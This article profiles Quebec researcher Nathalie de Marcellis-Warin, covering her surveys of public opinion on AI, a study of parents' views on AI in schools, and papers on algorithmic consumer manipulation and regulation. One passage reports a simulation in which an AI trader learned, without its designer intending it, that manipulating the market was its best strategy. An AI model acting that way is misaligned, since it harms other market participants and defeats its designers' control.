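De Marcellis-Warin came to AI through her work on data. In 2013 she published a working paper that applied game theory to companies' reputations on social media. A CIRANO report on big data, *Un état des lieux sur les données massives*, followed in 2014, according to EconPapers' *Details about Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*. Big data means collections of information too large or too varied for ordinary software to handle. Machine-learning systems, which find patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules, depend on such collections.

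### The Montréal Declaration and OBVIA

She then helped draw up the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for the responsible development of AI, published in 2018 after public consultation. Its ten principles include privacy, democratic participation and prudence. An older IVADO biography lists her as a member of the Declaration's development committee, while CIRANO says only that she contributed. It is unclear how much of the wording was hers.

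Accounts also differ on her role in creating OBVIA, the Quebec-based international observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technologies. The older biography calls her a co-founder, while her current IVADO profile says she contributed to its creation. Both could be true. She was listing OBVIA among her affiliations by December 2020.

She is scientific director for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys at OBVIA, which means finding out how people use AI and what they think of it. One of her early projects there was a barometer of the public's concerns about AI and the benefits people saw in it.

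### What Quebecers expected in 2018

By then she had surveyed Quebecers about AI. The CIRANO Barometer of April 2018 (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, *Baromètre CIRANO 2018*) found that 45% of 1,013 respondents were interested in AI and 35% were worried about its development. She concluded that Quebecers were more curious than worried, though a person can be both.

The definition of AI given to respondents may have affected their answers. It described AI as a program or robot able to think for itself beyond its initial programming, but its examples ranged from self-driving cars to smartphone-controlled heating, which does not fit that description. Some respondents may have been picturing a household gadget and others a humanlike robot.

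On work, 53% of respondents thought AI would cost many Quebecers their jobs, but only 17% expected to lose their own. CIRANO's *Quebecers are less worried about their own job* presents this as a contrast between people's views of the labour market and of their own situation. The two answers are compatible, however, because many people would be out of work if 17% of workers lost their jobs.

When asked what governments should do first, 54% of respondents chose support for workers laid off because of new technology, 47% chose protecting personal data, and 34% chose money for companies to train their staff. About 60% said they were willing to train. But 27% of manual and skilled workers feared for their own jobs, more than in the sample as a whole, and only 55% of them would take a course, compared with 71% of people with a graduate degree. Simply offering more courses could therefore help the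 people who need them least.

### A survey and 7.5 million tweets

Her fullest academic study of opinion on AI, *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025), combines that survey and a second one, of 1,000 people in 2021, with about 7.5 million posts from the same period on X, then called Twitter. The study uses natural language processing, a set of computer methods for sorting and interpreting text, to analyse the posts.

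The survey results show widespread concern and little trust:

| Subject | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about changes in people's work | 89% |
| Concern about privacy | 87% |
| Concern about cyberattacks | 87% |
| Concern about less human services | 86% |
| Concern about job losses | 82% |
| Acceptance of internet-connected devices | 23% |
| Confidence in government on privacy | 13% |
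| Confidence in government on cybersecurity | 12% |

The three researchers report that the concern stayed constant over the period, while people saw modestly more benefits, such as technical progress and efficiency. On X, they also found unease about ethics and the use of algorithms.

The figures on work are much higher than those CIRANO published in 2018, when 53% expected many job losses and 61% expected many workers' tasks to change. The difference is more likely to come from the higher figures including people who only "moderately" agreed than from a shift in opinion by 2021, since the level of concern stayed constant. On another question in the 2018 survey, about company performance, 34% gave that answer, so it could account for a gap of 28 or 29 points. If so, the 82% includes many people whose fear of job losses was mild.

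Comparing a survey with X is harder still. Each respondent counts roughly once in a survey, whereas one account on X can post hundreds of times and most people never post. The number of posts is also close to the population of Quebec, so many presumably came from people living elsewhere. People on X also choose what to post about, while survey respondents rate the topics researchers ask about. Posts can reveal worries that a questionnaire missed, but they cannot confirm that 87% of Quebecers are concerned about privacy.

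Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. According to ATN (2026), a digital-transformation institute at Université Laval, nearly half of Quebecers have used a generative AI tool, which produces text, images or other content on request. Among internet users who know of AI, 90% have at least one fear about it. The most common fears are fraud and cybercrime (58%), false news (57%) and the loss of human skills (50%). ATN asked different questions, so its figures cannot be used to measure whether concern has changed since 2021.

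The latest Barometer adds little on AI, which is not among its 57 issues. Only 6% of respondents named technological innovation as a main concern for Quebec, the lowest share of any category. However, the examples they saw for that category included genetically modified food, nanotechnology and identity theft, but not AI. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier discuss generative AI mainly as a source of disinformation, which fewer than half of respondents felt able to recognize.

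### Parents and professionals

Quebec's education ministry commissioned a more recent study, on AI in schools. Between October and December 2024, 3,264 parents completed an online questionnaire. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin (2025) used the responses to assess how acceptable parents found the technology in *Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire*.

Like the Barometer, the study considers perceived benefits, perceived risks and trust, along with people's sources of information. In its model of acceptability, trust affects how people weigh benefits against risks. Without trust, they may consider even strict safeguards inadequate and dismiss transparency as insincere.

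On a combined score, 65.3% of the parents fell in the highest third of the scale for perceived benefits. For perceived risks, 61.2% fell in the middle third and 32.8% in the highest. Their main worries included damage to the relationship between pupils and teachers and a loss of teachers' professional judgement. A quarter thought each of these was certain to happen. Parents trusted teachers most with school data, then schools, and had very little trust in government institutions.

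The benefits score probably overstates support for AI because parents rated the importance of possible benefits, such as spotting struggling pupils early. A parent can consider that benefit very important and still doubt that AI will provide it.

Another 10.9% firmly opposed AI in schools, and neither the benefits nor the proposed safeguards changed their minds. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call this position inflexible. They also write that understanding and trust are essential to avoid resistance, which makes opposition sound like an obstacle to manage. Some of these parents may have understood the proposal and still rejected it. But the researchers also want schools to involve parents actively and take their concerns into account.

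Parents' associations circulated the questionnaire, and the ministry later mentioned it in messages to school administrators, so the sample was not random. Parents with strong views or an interest in technology were probably more likely to answer, and 30.6% of respondents already used generative AI regularly.

In her newest project, also with Mondin, she is studying how well Quebec's professionals understand generative AI tools and how they use them. CIRANO lists no published report from it yet. The project follows CIRANO's *Les pratiques numériques des professionnels au Québec* (2021), a study with OBVIA of digital practices in the province's 55 regulated professions. These professions belong to orders whose task is to protect the public, and an engineer or pharmacist who relies on a wrong answer from a chatbot could harm the public as well as an employer.

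OBVIA surveyed 4,595 unionized workers in the second half of 2025 about how AI is affecting their jobs (Obvia, 2026). A committee of eleven unions and a scientific team ran the study, which is the first large Quebec survey of AI at work. It is not known to be part of de Marcellis-Warin's own research.

### How AI can manipulate consumers

In December 2020, de Marcellis-Warin published a working paper with Frédéric Marty of the French research agency CNRS, Eva Thelisson of the AI Transparency Institute and Thierry Warin of HEC Montréal. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* describes how companies can use algorithms to narrow customers' choices, steer their decisions or charge each of them as much as possible. Surveys may miss the resulting harm because they can only measure what people notice.

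A recommendation system narrows choice when it shows people only products like those they bought before. Steering usually works through dark patterns, which are designs that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise make. Some hurry the customer, such as a countdown clock or a message that only two rooms are left. Others add friction, which the economist Richard Thaler calls "sludge". A shop might advertise a rebate and then require buyers to send proof of purchase by post, knowing that many never will.

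The paper cites an experiment on dark patterns in which Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered a data-protection plan to 1,762 American internet users. With a neutral design, 11% accepted. Mild dark patterns raised this to 26% and aggressive ones to 42%.

AI could make such methods more precise. A company that shows every visitor a countdown clock will annoy some of them. If its software can predict who tends to buy on impulse, and when, it can show the clock only to those people. Such targeting is also harder to detect, because an inspector who visits the site may never see the clock. The experiment did not test this part of the argument, because it compared fixed designs, not ones tailored to individuals.

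Personalized pricing does a different kind of harm. Suppose three customers would pay at most $50, $80 and $100 for a product that costs almost nothing to supply. A seller who must set a single price earns the most at $80, taking $160 from two buyers, one of whom pays $20 less than her limit. If the seller can predict each customer's limit, it charges each of them that amount and takes $230. More people get the product, so the market is no less efficient, but none of them gains from the purchase.

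Consumers can also lose when competition weakens. Companies with large amounts of data can spot a promising rival early and copy or buy it. Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, so competition authorities have no conspiracy to prove.

### Counter-algorithms, company scores and regulation

Consumers can respond with their own software, which de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues call counter-algorithms. *Artificial intelligence and consumer manipulations* (de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and colleagues, 2022) mentions Shadowbid, a tool that lets shoppers set their highest price and automatically buys the product when its price falls below that level. Other tools can hide a user's identity or send companies false signals. Non-profit organizations can also combine data from many shoppers to detect practices that no single customer would see.

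But the people who most need these tools are the least likely to use them. Less educated consumers tend to be easier to manipulate and slower to notice it. A company can choose mild dark patterns that work on them without provoking better-informed customers, whose complaints would do more damage. Large companies also have more data and computing power than any consumer's software is likely to have.

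The 2020 paper proposes a trust index for companies, developed by the AI Transparency Institute. A company answers weighted questions about its data, security, algorithms, ethics and legal compliance. The scores show where it is weak, and it can publish them for customers and investors. Thelisson belonged to the institute, so the paper was recommending a tool from a co-author's organization. The paper's scores are only illustrations and cannot show whether companies with high scores manipulate their customers less. Because the index is voluntary, it may also attract mainly companies with few problems to disclose.

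Regulators have stronger powers. They can limit how often prices may change, and they can test pricing algorithms before companies use them, to see how quickly the algorithms start to collude. Once an algorithm is in use, regulators can look for pricing that would make no economic sense unless it were abusive, and require the company to explain it. But they first need a reliable idea of what a normal market looks like, and the more finely a company personalizes its offers, the harder that is to establish.

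In 2020, the four researchers thought lasting change would probably require legislation. But in 2022 they warned that rules imposed in advance and transparency requirements might be insufficient or even counterproductive, and they put more weight on counter-algorithms and self-assessment.

European law has since gone further. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, prohibits online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary sales pressure may not cause enough harm for the ban to apply. *AI and Consumer Protection*, a chapter that uses dark patterns as a case study, finds shortcomings in EU consumer law and calls for more regulation.

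The technology has also changed. Most of the paper's examples are pop-ups, preselected boxes and awkward menus, whereas a chatbot can adapt its sales pitch to each reply. Chatbots can also help consumers by comparing offers or explaining a contract. But 48% of generative AI users in Quebec use only ChatGPT, according to ATN, so many of them would depend on one company for that help.

### Her views on jobs, trust and regulation

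De Marcellis-Warin is broadly optimistic about AI. In 2020, she and her co-authors called it a "formidable revolution" whose benefits for markets and government had barely begun to appear. They argued that society would need new regulatory tools to obtain those benefits.

She takes a similar view of jobs. In 2018 she said that AI would inevitably redefine or eliminate some jobs but would also create new ones. She wanted the change to be "supported by a considerable effort in terms of training". In slides for a talk, de Marcellis-Warin (2023) cited a 2018 estimate by the Brookfield Institute in Toronto that automation seriously threatened 42% of Canadian workers within 10 or 20 years, equivalent to 1.73 million jobs in Quebec. That period ends in 2028 at the earliest, so it is too soon to judge the forecast. Such estimates measure how many jobs machines could affect, which may be far more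 than the number that disappear.

Her position on trust is clearest in the study of parents, where she and Mondin treat trust as the foundation of acceptance. Obvia's *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2025) lists the observatory's priorities as faster, safe adoption of AI and greater public trust, with support for skills and security. These priorities are the institution's, but they closely match her themes.

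She has supported firm liability rules. The 2020 paper argues for strict liability when machine-learning algorithms cause harm, so that whoever controls and benefits from a system must pay even if they were not careless. One reason it gives is a simulation by a researcher named Mizuta, in which an AI trader learned that manipulating the market was its best strategy, though its designer had not intended this. The simulation is a limited example of losing control of an AI system, and the paper concludes from it only that financial regulators need to prevent such behaviour.

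### R3AI

De Marcellis-Warin is now responsible for advancing R3AI, the IVADO research programme. The federal government supports it through the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which finances large university research programmes. The fund's document *R3AI* identifies two obstacles to making good use of AI.

One technical problem is that AI systems often fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. For example, a model trained on patients at one large hospital may make poor predictions at a rural clinic. R3AI brings AI researchers together with cognitive neuroscientists to study why people cope better than AI systems with unfamiliar situations, and to narrow the gap.

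The other obstacle is that organizations may introduce AI in ways that conflict with the law, ethics or how people work. R3AI therefore also studies how organizations adopt AI. It applies both kinds of research to drug and materials discovery, environmental emergencies, health systems, and the logistics problems these areas share.

Adoption is much closer to her own research than the technical work is, but R3AI goes further than her surveys in involving the public. It aims to develop AI systems in real settings with the people who will use them, including Indigenous Peoples and members of underrepresented groups. In the schools study, parents' associations helped prepare the questionnaire, and parents then rated benefits and risks that the researchers had listed. People who help build a system can ask for changes before it is used, or argue that it should not be used at all.
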